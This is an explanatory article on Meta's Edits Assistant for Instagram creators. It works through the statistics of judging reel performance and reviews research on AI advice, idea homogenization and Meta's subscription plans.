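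Explanations of why a video did well are much harder to check than its figures, but Meta promotes its tools as a way to get them. In the App Store listing for Edits, Instagram promises to help people "understand what affects your reels engagement." Meta suggested asking the Facebook assistant why one reel outperformed the rest, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest AI tool gives creators a 'brainstorming partner'*. In the announcement, which Net Influencer quoted, Meta called understanding why something resonated "one of the hardest questions for creators to answer."

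### What a better hook is worth

Some useful advice needs only arithmetic. Suppose the baker posts a 30-second reel about scoring, which means cutting the top of a loaf before it goes into the oven. After three seconds 60% of viewers are still watching, and at the end 30% are. For simplicity, assume that viewers leave at a steady rate during the first three seconds and at another steady rate after that.

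Average watch time is then the average share still watching in each stretch, multiplied by the length of that stretch and added up across the stretches. In the first three seconds the share falls from 100% to 60%, so it averages 80%, which gives 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 seconds. Over the other 27 seconds it averages 45%, which gives 0.45 × 27 = 12.15 seconds. The total is 14.55 seconds.

Now suppose a better hook keeps 70% of viewers past the third second, and that half of those people finish the reel, as before.

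| | Old hook | Better hook |
|---|---|---|
| Still watching at 3 seconds | 60% | 70% |
| Still watching at the end | 30% | 35% |
| Watch time from the first 3 seconds | 2.40 s | 2.55 s |
| Watch time from the other 27 seconds | 12.15 s | 14.18 s |
| **Average watch time** | **14.55 s** | **16.73 s** |

Average watch time rises by 15%. Almost all of the gain comes after the hook, because the extra viewers stay for part of the remaining 27 seconds. An adviser therefore has good reason to look at the opening first.

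But the extra viewers may be less interested than the ones who would have stayed without the new hook. If the new hook keeps 70% of viewers at three seconds but still only 30% at the end, average watch time is 16.05 seconds, a rise of 10%. A misleading hook could do worse, since people who feel tricked may leave all at once.

The assistant could do this calculation for any reel with a retention curve. The baker would learn how many seconds of watching a ten-point improvement would add, but not which opening would produce that improvement. The assistant has to compare reels with different openings to find that out.

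### One hit among ten reels

Suppose the baker has posted ten reels, five of which opened with a question. The views are in thousands:

| Opening | Views of the five reels | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question | 4, 5, 6, 7, 48 | 14 | 6 |
| Something else | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 7 |

An assistant that compares means (ordinary averages) would report that questions double the baker's views, but one that compares medians (middle values) would find that reels with a question did slightly worse. Both calculations are correct. The question reels have the higher mean only because of the reel with 48,000 views. Without it, they average 5,500.

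Luck could easily produce a lead like this. If the opening made no difference, each reel would have got the same views with any opening, and any five of the ten could equally have been the question reels. There are 252 ways to divide the ten reels into two groups of five. In 120 of them, or 48%, the first group's mean is at least 7,000 views higher, as the question reels' was, and in another 120 the second group's mean is higher by that much. So a gap of 7,000 or more appears in 240 of the 252 divisions, because one group has to contain the hit.

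The real data would therefore give the baker almost no reason to open with questions. An assistant should say so, or at least mention that one reel accounts for the result. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Edits Assistant does this. Hutchinson quotes Meta as saying that the assistant can "spot patterns in your performance over time", and the question reels' lead would count as such a pattern even though it comes from one reel.

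The more features an assistant compares, the more likely it is to find a false pattern. It can compare reels by opening, length, music, subject, weekday, caption and dozens of other features. Suppose it checks 20 features that have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking important by luck. If the features are unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The baker would see only the one that stood out, not the other 19 that the assistant checked.

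### Why did the starter reel get more saves?

More reels would reduce the role of luck, but they wouldn't remove confounding, where a third factor affects both things that seem to be connected. Suppose ten of the baker's reels open on the finished loaf or cake and average 9,000 views, while ten others open some other way and average 6,000. The whole difference could come from the topic, even though it seems to favor showing the result first. Say eight of the first ten reels were about sourdough, against two of the second ten. If sourdough reels get 10,000 views and all others get 5,000, whatever the opening, the averages would be 9,000 and 6,000.

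An assistant could catch this by comparing sourdough reels only with each other, if it checked each reel's subject. But reels differ in many ways. 林 lists the time of posting, length, subject and audience, and The Next Web's *Meta launches an AI assistant* raised the same problem for the Facebook tool, which is how to tell whether the hook, the timing or the format made a reel succeed. Twenty reels are too few to hold all of these constant at once.

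The audience is the most awkward of them, because Instagram chooses it, and a reel's save rate can fall when it reaches people who are less interested in the subject. The starter reel had a save rate of 4% on a reach of 3,000, and the loaf reel had 2% on a reach of 9,000. Suppose Instagram first showed the loaf reel to 3,000 keen bakers, who also saved it at 4%, and then to 6,000 people with a weaker interest in bread, who saved it at 1%. That would give 120 saves plus 60, which matches the loaf reel's total of 180. Keen bakers would then have found both reels equally worth saving, and the loaf reel's rate would be lower because it spread further. An assistant comparing the two rates might instead conclude that starter is the better subject, or that the loaf reel lacks a useful tip.

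The baker's statistics fit either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, the assistant would need save rates for similar groups of viewers. Instagram could calculate these, but Meta hasn't said that it gives them to the assistant.

Another error arises because the baker is most likely to open the chat after a flop. Suppose most of the baker's reels get about 6,000 views, the latest got 2,000, and the next one, made with the assistant's advice, gets 5,500. That reel would probably have done better than the last even without the advice, but the baker may credit the advice anyway. An unusually bad result is usually partly bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to be as bad twice in a row. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also happens after a hit. If a reel gets 48,000 views, the next will almost certainly get fewer, and the baker may blame whatever changed in between.

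### The same songs in eight worlds

No one can tell from a single reel how much of its success was luck, because the baker can't post it again to the same people as if they had never seen it. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to do something similar with songs in an experiment usually known as Music Lab, which they reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

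The researchers built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands, and 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited from a site popular with teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. The software randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, called worlds, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the experiment repeated the same process eight times.

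The researchers used the group without download counts to measure how much people liked each song when nobody influenced them. In the eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than in that group, and different songs became popular in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. In his New York Times article *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 songs without influence, first in one world and 40th in another.

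The researchers ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in an unranked grid and then in a list ordered by downloads. Hits were bigger and harder to predict with the ranked list.

A creator in the world where "Lockdown" came first would have had many statistics about its success, and an assistant could have written a convincing account of what the band did right. The assistant could have explained the same song's failure just as convincingly in the world where it came 40th.

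Instagram has no single chart, and it relies less on the first few viewers than it used to, so the effect may not be the same size for reels as it was in Music Lab. But early reactions still matter on Instagram, much as early downloads moved songs up the list in Music Lab, and the baker sees only one of the outcomes a reel could have had.

### Can AI predict which videos will do well?

Recent research suggests that a video's content helps predict its success, which it could not do if success were mostly luck. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI models trained on SnapUGC, a collection of short videos made by ordinary users. Both models used pictures and text, and one also used sound. Each did about as well as the best earlier methods, and together they won a 2025 competition in predicting engagement with short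 videos.

Engagement is probably easier to predict than views, because it depends more on how people react to a video than on how many people the ranking system shows it to. *MVP* (2025) describes the winning system in another contest that year, on the popularity of social media videos. It lists visual features, text, facts about the user who posted the video and context as influences on popularity, so the researchers designed the system to use more than the videos themselves.

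This makes such predictions less useful to the baker than they sound. Across millions of accounts, a model can get many predictions roughly right just from who posted the video, since accounts with a million followers usually get more views than accounts with 2,000. But the baker wants to know which of two bread reels will do better on the same account. Followers, reputation and most of the context are the same for both, so the model has to rely on the differences between the videos, which give it less information.

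Both contests date from 2025, and winning one only means that a system beat its rivals. Newer models probably do better. Researchers have tried many other approaches. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) cites one that looks up similar earlier videos before making a prediction and another that simulates a social network. Better models can't remove the luck, though. Someone with perfect taste in music could have picked out the strongest songs in Music Lab, but couldn't have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would come first.

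A model can accurately predict which reels will do well without showing why they do. For example, reels with a marble worktop may do well because people with expensive kitchens also tend to own good cameras. A model could use the worktop to make accurate predictions, but buying one might not help the baker's reels.

### Testing the advice

The baker has to try a new hook to find out whether it works, and Instagram offers two tools for this. The first is the trial reel, which goes to strangers first. JCK (2026), a jewelry trade magazine, reported in April that trial reels were reaching more users. A trial reel's results leave out loyal followers, who might watch anything the baker posts, and a failed experiment doesn't bother them. The baker can decide afterwards whether to share the reel with them.

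The second tool is Edits' option to make several versions of one video. The Next Web described it as a way to "A/B test performance before publishing". An A/B test shows version A to some people and version B to others and compares the results. Two versions of the scoring reel could have the same subject, length, music and ending, and differ only in the first three seconds. This would remove most of the confounding that makes old reels hard to compare.

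In a proper experiment, though, chance alone must decide who sees which version. Meta hasn't explained how Instagram divides the viewers. If the ranking system treats the versions as two separate reels, it may show A mostly to keen bakers and B mostly to people who like kitchens, and B will look worse simply because of its audience. The gap can then grow as early reactions come in. Posting the versions on different days adds another difference. Instagram's rule against reels that someone has already posted could also limit the reach of the second version, unless Instagram makes an exception for tests.

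Even if Instagram divides viewers at random, an account the size of the baker's can test hooks but will rarely have enough viewers to test sends. Suppose the baker wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Each version then needs about 350 viewers to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share still watching at three seconds, and about 1,500 to detect a rise from 60% to 65%. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share who send the reel to a friend, each version needs about 7,700 viewers, and the two together would need more than the loaf and starter reels reached combined.

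A trial among strangers also doesn't show how followers will react, and a result for one reel may not hold for the next. For example, a question might work in a reel about scoring bread, which puzzles beginners, but not in one about cinnamon buns.

The baker can get around some of this without help from Instagram. Before filming the next ten reels, the baker writes down the ten subjects and draws five from a bowl. Those five reels open with a question and the others don't. Because the draw is random, the question openings can't systematically go with the best subjects or days. The baker then compares the two groups by the share of viewers still watching at three seconds, which one hit can't distort the way it distorts average views.

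The 252 divisions now give a valid test because the draw was equally likely to produce any of them. If each of the five reels with a question keeps more viewers than any of the five without, luck alone would produce that result only 1 time in 252, or about 0.4% of the time. At two reels a week, the baker would have the result in five weeks.

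## Does AI advice help creators, and does it make their work more alike?

The baker's draw from the bowl can show whether question openings work on one account. Showing that Edits Assistant helps creators in general would require a much larger experiment that randomly chooses which creators get the assistant. Meta runs experiments all the time and could easily run this one. But as of early December 2026, nobody has published a measured effect of the assistant on views, follows, income or anything else. The nearest evidence comes from Meta's figures for Edits as a whole and from experiments with other AI tools.

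### Meta's figures for Edits

The Next Web reported that, in Meta's June figures, videos made with Edits had a 10% higher save rate and a 2% higher reshare rate. These figures predate the assistant's release, so they don't measure its effect. They are also weak evidence about the effect of the rest of the app, because creators chose whether to use it.

A small difference in who uses Edits would be enough to produce Meta's 10% gap. Suppose careful creators get a save rate of 3% and casual creators 1%, whichever app they edit in, and every video reaches the same number of people. If careful creators make 60% of the videos edited in Edits but 50% of all other videos, the save rate is 2.2% for Edits videos and 2.0% for the rest. The rate for Edits videos is then 10% higher even though the app had no effect on saves.

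The choice of subject could have the same effect. People save recipes and tutorials to use later but rarely save jokes, and an app with a teleprompter may appeal to people who teach things. Meta could get closer to an answer by comparing each creator's reels from before and after they switched to Edits. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because some people probably switch just when they decide to take their account more seriously.

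For a creator who wants strangers to see a reel, the 2% probably matters more than the 10%, because Mosseri's three main ranking signals include sends but not saves. On the loaf reel, the 2% would mean about 92 shares instead of 90. A difference that small is very hard to measure. If 1% of viewers normally share a reel, a trial as strict as the baker's hook test would need nearly four million viewers in each group to detect a rise to 1.02%. Meta has enough viewers for a trial that large, but hardly any outside researcher could reach that many.

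### AI titles for a million creators

A large short-video platform in Asia did run a trial of AI writing help on that scale, working with Zhang, Sun and colleagues for two weeks in August 2023 (*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, 2024). More than two million creators posted videos during the trial. The platform randomly chose about half of them and offered them an AI-written title for each upload, which they could accept, change or ignore. A language model that can also process images wrote the title from several frames of the video and any text in them. The other creators could only write their own titles.

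The platform counted a "valid watch" when someone stayed for at least seven seconds, or to the end of a shorter video.

| Comparison | Valid watches | Time watched |
|---|---|---|
| All creators who got the offer | +1.6% | +0.9% |
| Creators who used the AI title | +7.1% | +4.1% |
| Videos whose makers would have written a title anyway | −37.9% | −32.6% |
| Each 10% drop in similarity between the AI title and the final one | +9.8% | +9.2% |

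The average gain was small because most creators didn't use the titles. If the offer changed only the videos whose creators accepted an AI title, those videos made up about 23% of the total (1.6 divided by 7.1). The figures for time watched give almost the same share.

Viewers hardly noticed the titles, which appeared in small type in a corner of the screen. The benefit came mostly through the ranking system, which used the AI titles to better predict who would like a video, share it or follow its maker. Before the trial, about 39% of videos had no title, so the system had less information for matching them with viewers. A caption written by Edits Assistant might help the baker in a similar way, but the gain on Instagram in 2026 could be smaller because a language model there already records the topic of every public reel.

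AI titles did harm when they replaced titles that creators would have written themselves. The estimate of 37.9% is less certain than the averages, because nobody can observe what creators who had the tool would have done without it. It is still believable that the effect was harmful, because creators know things about a video that the footage doesn't show. A baker, for example, may know that a reel is for people whose dough always sticks, which a few frames of kneading wouldn't reveal.

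The videos that did best had titles that creators had heavily rewritten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence in favor of people writing with AI, and some of the 1,925 creators they surveyed said that the AI's title had given them an idea for a better one. But the study randomized only who was offered an AI title, and creators chose whether to rewrite it. Those who did probably also put more effort into the video, so the rewriting may explain only part of the videos' success.

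Less skilled creators gained an additional 1.6% in valid watches over the others, because they had left the title blank more often. News and reviews gained about 3% less than entertainment such as personal vlogs. The baker's tutorials are probably closer to reviews than to entertainment.

### Business advice in Kenya

Edits Assistant also gives advice that a creator has to weigh and carry out, which takes more judgment than filling in a missing title. The best experiment on advice of that kind involved small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and randomly assigned some of them an AI business adviser. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and the owners could ask it anything. The five-month trial measured revenue and profit, which are better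 measures of success than views. Nobody has published a comparable trial on creators' incomes.

The researchers found no clear effect on average. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The gap between the two groups is better established than either figure alone. If half of all businesses lose 10% and the other half gain 15%, the average gain is 2.5%, which is hard to detect when small firms' incomes vary so much from month to month.

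Both groups of owners asked the adviser similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it, which seems to explain the split.

Suppose the assistant gives the baker five suggestions for reels: post every day, use a trending song, film by a window, show the finished loaf first and cut the kneading. An experienced creator with one free evening a week would ignore the advice to post every day, because it would mean worse videos. A beginner might start with it because it sounds like the most serious commitment, and soon give up.

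The models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4 and probably give fewer bad suggestions, so users have fewer chances to pick one. Edits Assistant also has the creator's statistics, while the Kenyan owners presumably had to describe their businesses themselves. But the statistics don't include the baker's oven, free evenings or patience, so the baker still has to tell the assistant about them or choose among its suggestions. Statistics can also make weak advice more persuasive, for instance when the advice is based on a pattern that comes from one lucky reel.

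In the two trials, weaker creators gained more from AI titles, but weaker businesses did worse with AI advice. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A title is nearly always better than a blank, and the creator can accept it with one tap. Good business advice helps only someone who can tell which parts of it fit. Edits Assistant helps with both captions and strategy, so a beginner may do well to accept its help with captions but be slower to follow its strategy advice.

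### What happens when everyone gets the same tip

A trial can also make advice look more valuable than it will be once everybody has it. Suppose 100 bakers compete for a million views and normally get 10,000 each. Half of them start showing the finished loaf first, which makes their reels 10% more likely to win a place in someone's feed. They now get about 10,480 views each, and the others get about 9,520. A researcher comparing the two groups would correctly report a 10% advantage. If the other 50 then copy the opening, everyone goes back to getting 10,000 views.

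Total viewing isn't fixed, because people may watch more if the reels get better. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a gain, since better descriptions helped the platform match videos with suitable viewers. Creators with the tool may still have drawn some of their extra viewing from the million creators without it. The advantage from a hook seems more likely to fade, since a hook works partly because viewers haven't just seen five others like it.

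Advice about trends could lose its value even faster. A tip to use a song that is rising on Monday may help the first thousand creators who get it, but the song may be everywhere by the time the baker has a free evening to film.

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) studies this problem using a digital twin, a simulated copy of a short-video platform. In one set of experiments, some simulated creators get AI guidance on what to post, how to package it and when to publish. The researchers want to know whether this raises engagement and earnings without concentrating them on fewer creators, and whether trends become unstable when many people follow the same "best-practice" advice at once. They note that such guidance is already common, and that TikTok's Symphony Assistant offers ideas and scripts. A simulation is a good way to find out how AI guidance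 could cause problems, but it relies on assumptions about how creators respond to advice, and real creators on Instagram may respond differently.

### The objection that reels will become generic

Andrew Hutchinson of Social Media Today made the best-known criticism of the assistant on launch day, arguing that handing the thinking to an AI tool seems counterproductive because a creator's own vision is presumably what attracted an audience. Hutchinson added that Instagram could also become more "generic and homogenized" because the assistant bases its recommendations partly on trends. The Verge also asked what happens when platforms tell everyone how to optimize.

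Hutchinson made the second point conditional on creators all following similar automated advice, and granted that there is some logic in taking inspiration from trends. Creators had been doing this long before the assistant existed, and Edits already had templates and a feed of trending audio to help them. The assistant should therefore be compared with the imitation that already goes on.

Meta has two replies. The first is that the assistant does the research while the creator makes the work. El Khyat (2026) reported this position in *Instagram built an AI that will literally tell you what to post* but was only partly reassured, concluding that "The algorithm is becoming your content strategist." The second reply is that the advice is personal. Begeek wrote that Meta isn't promising generic tips for every account. If the advice starts from each account's own figures, it ought to differ between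 accounts.

### Writers who kept control still wrote similar stories

An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), gives reason to doubt the reply about creative control. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. One group worked without help, a second could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea of about three sentences, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which had involved AI.

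Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by writers without AI. Usefulness included things like whether a publisher might want the story. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and raters found their stories up to 26.6% better written.

Doshi and Hauser then measured how much the stories resembled each other. Software turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as Instagram's ranking system does with posts. Two lists can be compared with a measure called cosine similarity:

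similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. By this measure, the stories in the AI groups were up to 10.7% more alike than those in the group without AI.

These writers had as much control as Meta promises creators, since they could decline the AI's idea and wrote the stories themselves. Their stories still became more alike because many of them started from similar ideas. A creator who makes every creative choice can still produce work close to that of others who asked the same adviser, so Meta's first reply doesn't answer Hutchinson's worry about sameness. It better answers the worry about individual creators, since the raters found the AI-assisted stories more novel.

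Each writer had a good reason to take the idea, but the collection as a whole became less varied. The same could be true of reels. A baker gains from a better opening and is hardly hurt if it makes bread videos in general slightly more predictable.

### Nine people invent the same toy

Later research found the same problem in brainstorming. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, reanalyzed data from earlier experiments. The original researchers had found that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made people's individual ideas more creative. Meincke and colleagues looked at the ideas as a set and found that they were less diverse when people used ChatGPT.

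One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's. Nine of them, working separately, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People who worked without ChatGPT all came up with different toys.

This is closer to what the baker would do in Edits, where "Suggest three reels" is also a request for ideas. A baker who gets "Three mistakes that ruin your sourdough" may be pleased with it, but can't tell how many others got the same suggestion. Seeing the overlap requires comparing many people's answers, which Meta can do but creators can't.

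Switching to another company's chatbot may not make creators' work much less alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers and compared how different language models responded to them. Individual models repeated themselves a lot, and models from different companies often gave very similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

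Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have trained newer ones to vary their answers more. But a likely cause of the similarity is that companies train on much of the same text and reward the kinds of answer that most people like, and it isn't clear that they have stopped doing either.

Generic material is a risk for viewers as well as creators. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) concluded that AI writing tools can make it easier for people to join in, but that careless use could fill platforms with generic and inauthentic posts. Participants wrote comments in three ten-minute online discussions, then rated the content and one another. The findings are only loosely relevant to reels because the participants didn't make videos.

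Some evidence also suggests that AI can make ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Before answering, participants saw example ideas, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI examples did not make people's individual ideas more creative, but it made the ideas more varied as a set. Unlike the inventors in the toy experiment, who could ask ChatGPT for the answer, these participants saw a mix of examples and then had to think of something themselves.

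### Would personal advice differ between accounts?

In the story and toy experiments, and in *Artificial Hivemind*, the models got much the same request from everyone. Edits Assistant adds the creator's own figures and comments to each question, so its answers could vary far more, but none of the three studies can show whether they do.

In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated the story experiment with one change. They had the model write starting ideas as ten invented personas with different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and favorite genres, instead of taking every idea from the same plain request. Plots from the same persona were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.92, but the average between different personas was only 0.20. The stories people wrote from this mixed pool were as varied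 as those written without AI.

So Meta's second reply could be right. A language model can give varied suggestions if it gets varied enough information about the people it is writing for. But Wan and Kalman deliberately made their personas different, and many Instagram accounts are similar. A baker in Ohio and a baker in Oregon may have the same kind of audience, the same comments about sticky dough and the same drop in viewers after three seconds, so the assistant might give them similar suggestions.

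Accounts with different statistics may still get the same advice. Suppose viewers leave the Ohio baker's reel because it opens on a bag of flour, and leave the Oregon baker's because it opens with a long greeting. The assistant could diagnose each problem correctly and tell both bakers to show the finished loaf first. Their reels would then open the same way, even though each baker got a different explanation.

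The trend data also tends to make suggestions more alike, because it is the one named input that doesn't come from the creator's own account. Different creators will get more similar suggestions if the assistant relies heavily on trends, and probably less similar ones if it relies on comments. Meta hasn't said how much weight each gets. Creators can shift the balance toward comments by asking, for example, which question keeps coming up under their sourdough reels instead of what is popular this week.

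If the assistant's advice makes videos more alike, the similarity would probably appear in their form before their subject matter. The assistant has no reason to change a creator's subject, but it might give a gardener and a baker the same structure, with the result first, a problem by the third second and a question at the end. The story experiment measured similarity of meaning, so it would miss some of this similarity in structure.

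### Advice can also narrow a single account

Personal advice, unlike generic advice, risks making a creator's new videos more like their old ones. Suppose soup reels would average 8,000 views on the baker's account and bread reels 6,000. The baker tries one soup reel, and by bad luck it gets only 3,000. An adviser that always recommends the subject with the best record will then recommend bread. If the baker follows that advice, soup's average stays at 3,000 and the baker never finds out that soup would have done better. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

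Instagram's own success story depended on the owner of @turnipvegan filming the greenhouse before any figures supported it. An assistant with only cooking videos to study would have had no figures on greenhouse videos. It might still have suggested one based on trends or the audience's other interests, but the suggestion would have been a guess.

It is unknown whether Edits Assistant encourages creators to experiment or to repeat themselves. A cautious creator can plan some reels without its advice, say one in five, and use them for subjects that the statistics don't support. At two reels a week, that is about 20 a year, enough to try several new subjects more than once.

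### How anyone could find out

Researchers could use the staggered release to measure sameness on Instagram itself. Creators in the United States got the assistant at launch, and creators in Canada didn't. Researchers could collect English-language reels about bread from both countries, from before and after the launch, and measure how similar the openings and captions were. Suppose average similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.46 in the United States and from 0.40 to 0.43 in Canada. The shared rise of 0.03 would reflect trends that affected everyone, and the extra 0.03 in the United States might be due to the assistant.

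Comparing American and Canadian reels could understate how much the assistant makes creators' work alike. Creators in the two countries copy each other, so any convergence would spread across the border and shrink the difference. The assistant may also have few American users, in which case the effect across all American reels would be tiny even if those users' reels had become very alike. Outside researchers can't see who used the assistant, but Meta can, and it already has most of what it would need to do the study well.

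Until someone does, the baker can borrow a few habits from the experiments. One is to write down some ideas before opening the chat, because the writers whose work became more alike had started from the AI's idea. Another is to ask for a long list of deliberately different suggestions. Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Terwiesch found in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) that GPT-4's ideas were nearly as varied as those of a group of people when it worked in steps, first listing many ideas and then revising them to be bolder and more distinct. The baker should also rewrite whatever the assistant drafts, adding details it can't have, such as the cheap oven that burns everything on the left side.

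## Why does Meta offer the assistant, and whose interests does its advice serve?

Meta pays to run an adviser that the baker can use for free. The Next Web suggested in June that Meta wants creators to stay in its own apps instead of taking their brainstorming and statistics to tools like ChatGPT. This was the outlet's interpretation, not a statement from Meta, but it makes commercial sense because a baker who plans a reel in Edits will probably edit it there and post it on Instagram first, while one who plans in ChatGPT could just as easily make a video for YouTube.

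Meta also earns more when people have better reels to watch, because they stay longer and see more ads. Creators supply much of what they watch. Meta's advertising revenue was $55 billion in one quarter of early 2026, up a third from a year earlier, according to The Keyword's *meta launches paid plans across its apps*.

Subscriptions are a newer source of income. Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, and *meta enters consumer ai race with paid meta one subscriptions* described intense pressure from investors to show a return. Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs* presented the paid plans as a way to rely less on advertising.

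Subscription revenue is so far small by Meta's standards. Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) gave a total of 15 million subscriptions and trials by mid-September. If all of those people paid $7.99 a month, Meta would take in about $360 million a quarter, or 0.7% of its quarterly advertising revenue. A 1% rise in advertising revenue would bring in $550 million. The assistant can account for only a small part of either sum, but its help in making reels is probably worth more to Meta than its help in selling subscriptions.

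Meta may also want more people to use its AI. Nine in ten American internet users have heard of Meta AI, its general chatbot, but 28.3% have tried it, according to a survey in EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*. Creators who can already get a general chatbot elsewhere have more reason to try an assistant that uses information about their own videos than another general chatbot.

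### What Meta One costs, and what it adds

Meta launched Meta One worldwide on September 15, 2026, with an announcement titled "Introducing Meta One". Bell (2026) reported in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* that the plans range from $2.99 to $499 a month. The contents of the plans below come from Meta's list, and the prices come from BIZNEWS365's summary of the announcement, *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (2026). Each of the four plans for creators and businesses also includes the benefits of the one before it.

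| Plan | Monthly price | Some of what subscribers get |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Extra features in WhatsApp |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $3.99 each | Extra features in that app |
| Core | $7.99 | All three Plus plans and more AI-made images and videos |
| Premium | $19.99 | A larger AI allowance than Core |
| Essential (creators and businesses) | from $14.99 | Verified badge, protection from impersonators, 3 TB of storage for Edits projects |
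| Advanced | from $49.99 | Comparison with similar accounts, older insights, export of insights to a spreadsheet, 6 TB |
| Expert | from $149 | More links in reels, more customer support, 15 TB |
| Max | from $499 | A call with a strategy adviser every six months, 30 TB |

Prices vary by country. In India, Advanced costs ₹2,099 a month, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (2026).

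None of these descriptions mentions Edits Assistant. Meta's list does promise Essential subscribers more use of the similar assistant for Facebook creators, and Reuters reported that Meta One would expand to Edits "soon". If Meta charges for Edits Assistant, it will most likely do so through Edits Plus, a separate plan it previewed in September. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta shares more information on Edits Plus subscriptions*, the plan will include more AI usage and 200 GB of storage, but Meta had not announced a price by October 21. The baker therefore couldn't yet work out what an extra question to the assistant would cost.

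How the limits reset may matter as much as their size. On a general help page about its AI features, Meta says that free users who run out can wait for a daily limit to refresh, but subscribers have to wait for their next billing cycle. If Edits Plus works the same way, a subscriber who plans a month of reels in one weekend could use up the limit and have to wait weeks, while a free user could continue the next day.

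### The same baker with another adviser

The Meta product most similar to Edits Assistant is the company's assistant for Facebook creators. According to Meta's list of plans, that assistant also covers how creators earn money from the platform. Meta hasn't named income among the data that Edits Assistant reads, so a baker who wants to know which videos earn the most would get more from the Facebook tool, as long as the videos are on Facebook.

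YouTube announced its own assistant, Ask Studio, earlier, in September 2025. It is a chat inside YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels, and it answers questions about a channel's statistics, sums up comments and suggests ideas. YouTube Studio also has the Inspiration tab, which generates video ideas, and a test that shows different thumbnails to different viewers and picks a winner by watch time. Creators can check advice against the test's results, although the test doesn't cover the opening seconds of a video.

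TikTok's Symphony Assistant is aimed more at advertisers. In October 2025, TikTok announced AI Outline, a tool for ordinary creators that turns an idea into a hook and a list of points to cover. CapCut's AI tools do more of the editing than Edits Assistant, because they write scripts and cut clips automatically. CapCut charges for many of them.

| Adviser | What it can draw on | Main use | Price and availability |
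|---|---|---|---|
| Edits Assistant | Instagram statistics, comments, trends, audience interests | Explaining results, ideas, scripts | Free up to a daily limit; United States first |
| Facebook creator assistant | Facebook performance, audience and monetization | Explaining results, ideas | Free to start for eligible creators |
| YouTube's Ask Studio | YouTube statistics and comments | Explaining results, ideas | Part of the free YouTube Studio; United States first |
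| TikTok's Symphony Assistant | TikTok trends and what the user types | Ads, ideas, scripts | Free with a business account |
| General chatbot | Whatever the creator provides | Almost anything in writing or analysis | Free versions with limits; most countries |

The assistant's main advantage over a general chatbot is access to the baker's Instagram statistics, and Meta controls that access. A general chatbot has only the statistics the baker gives it, but it can combine data that the platforms keep separate, such as Instagram views, TikTok views and sales of sourdough classes. It is also likely to be at least as good at the arithmetic, since the strongest public models come from other companies.

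The easiest way to take Instagram insights to another company's chatbot is to export them to a spreadsheet, which requires the Advanced plan, starting at $49.99 a month. Asking Meta's own assistant about them is free. The baker can also copy the numbers from the screen or upload screenshots. Copying six statistics for each of ten reels means entering 60 numbers, which takes about 15 minutes. An account with 500 reels would have 3,000 numbers to copy.

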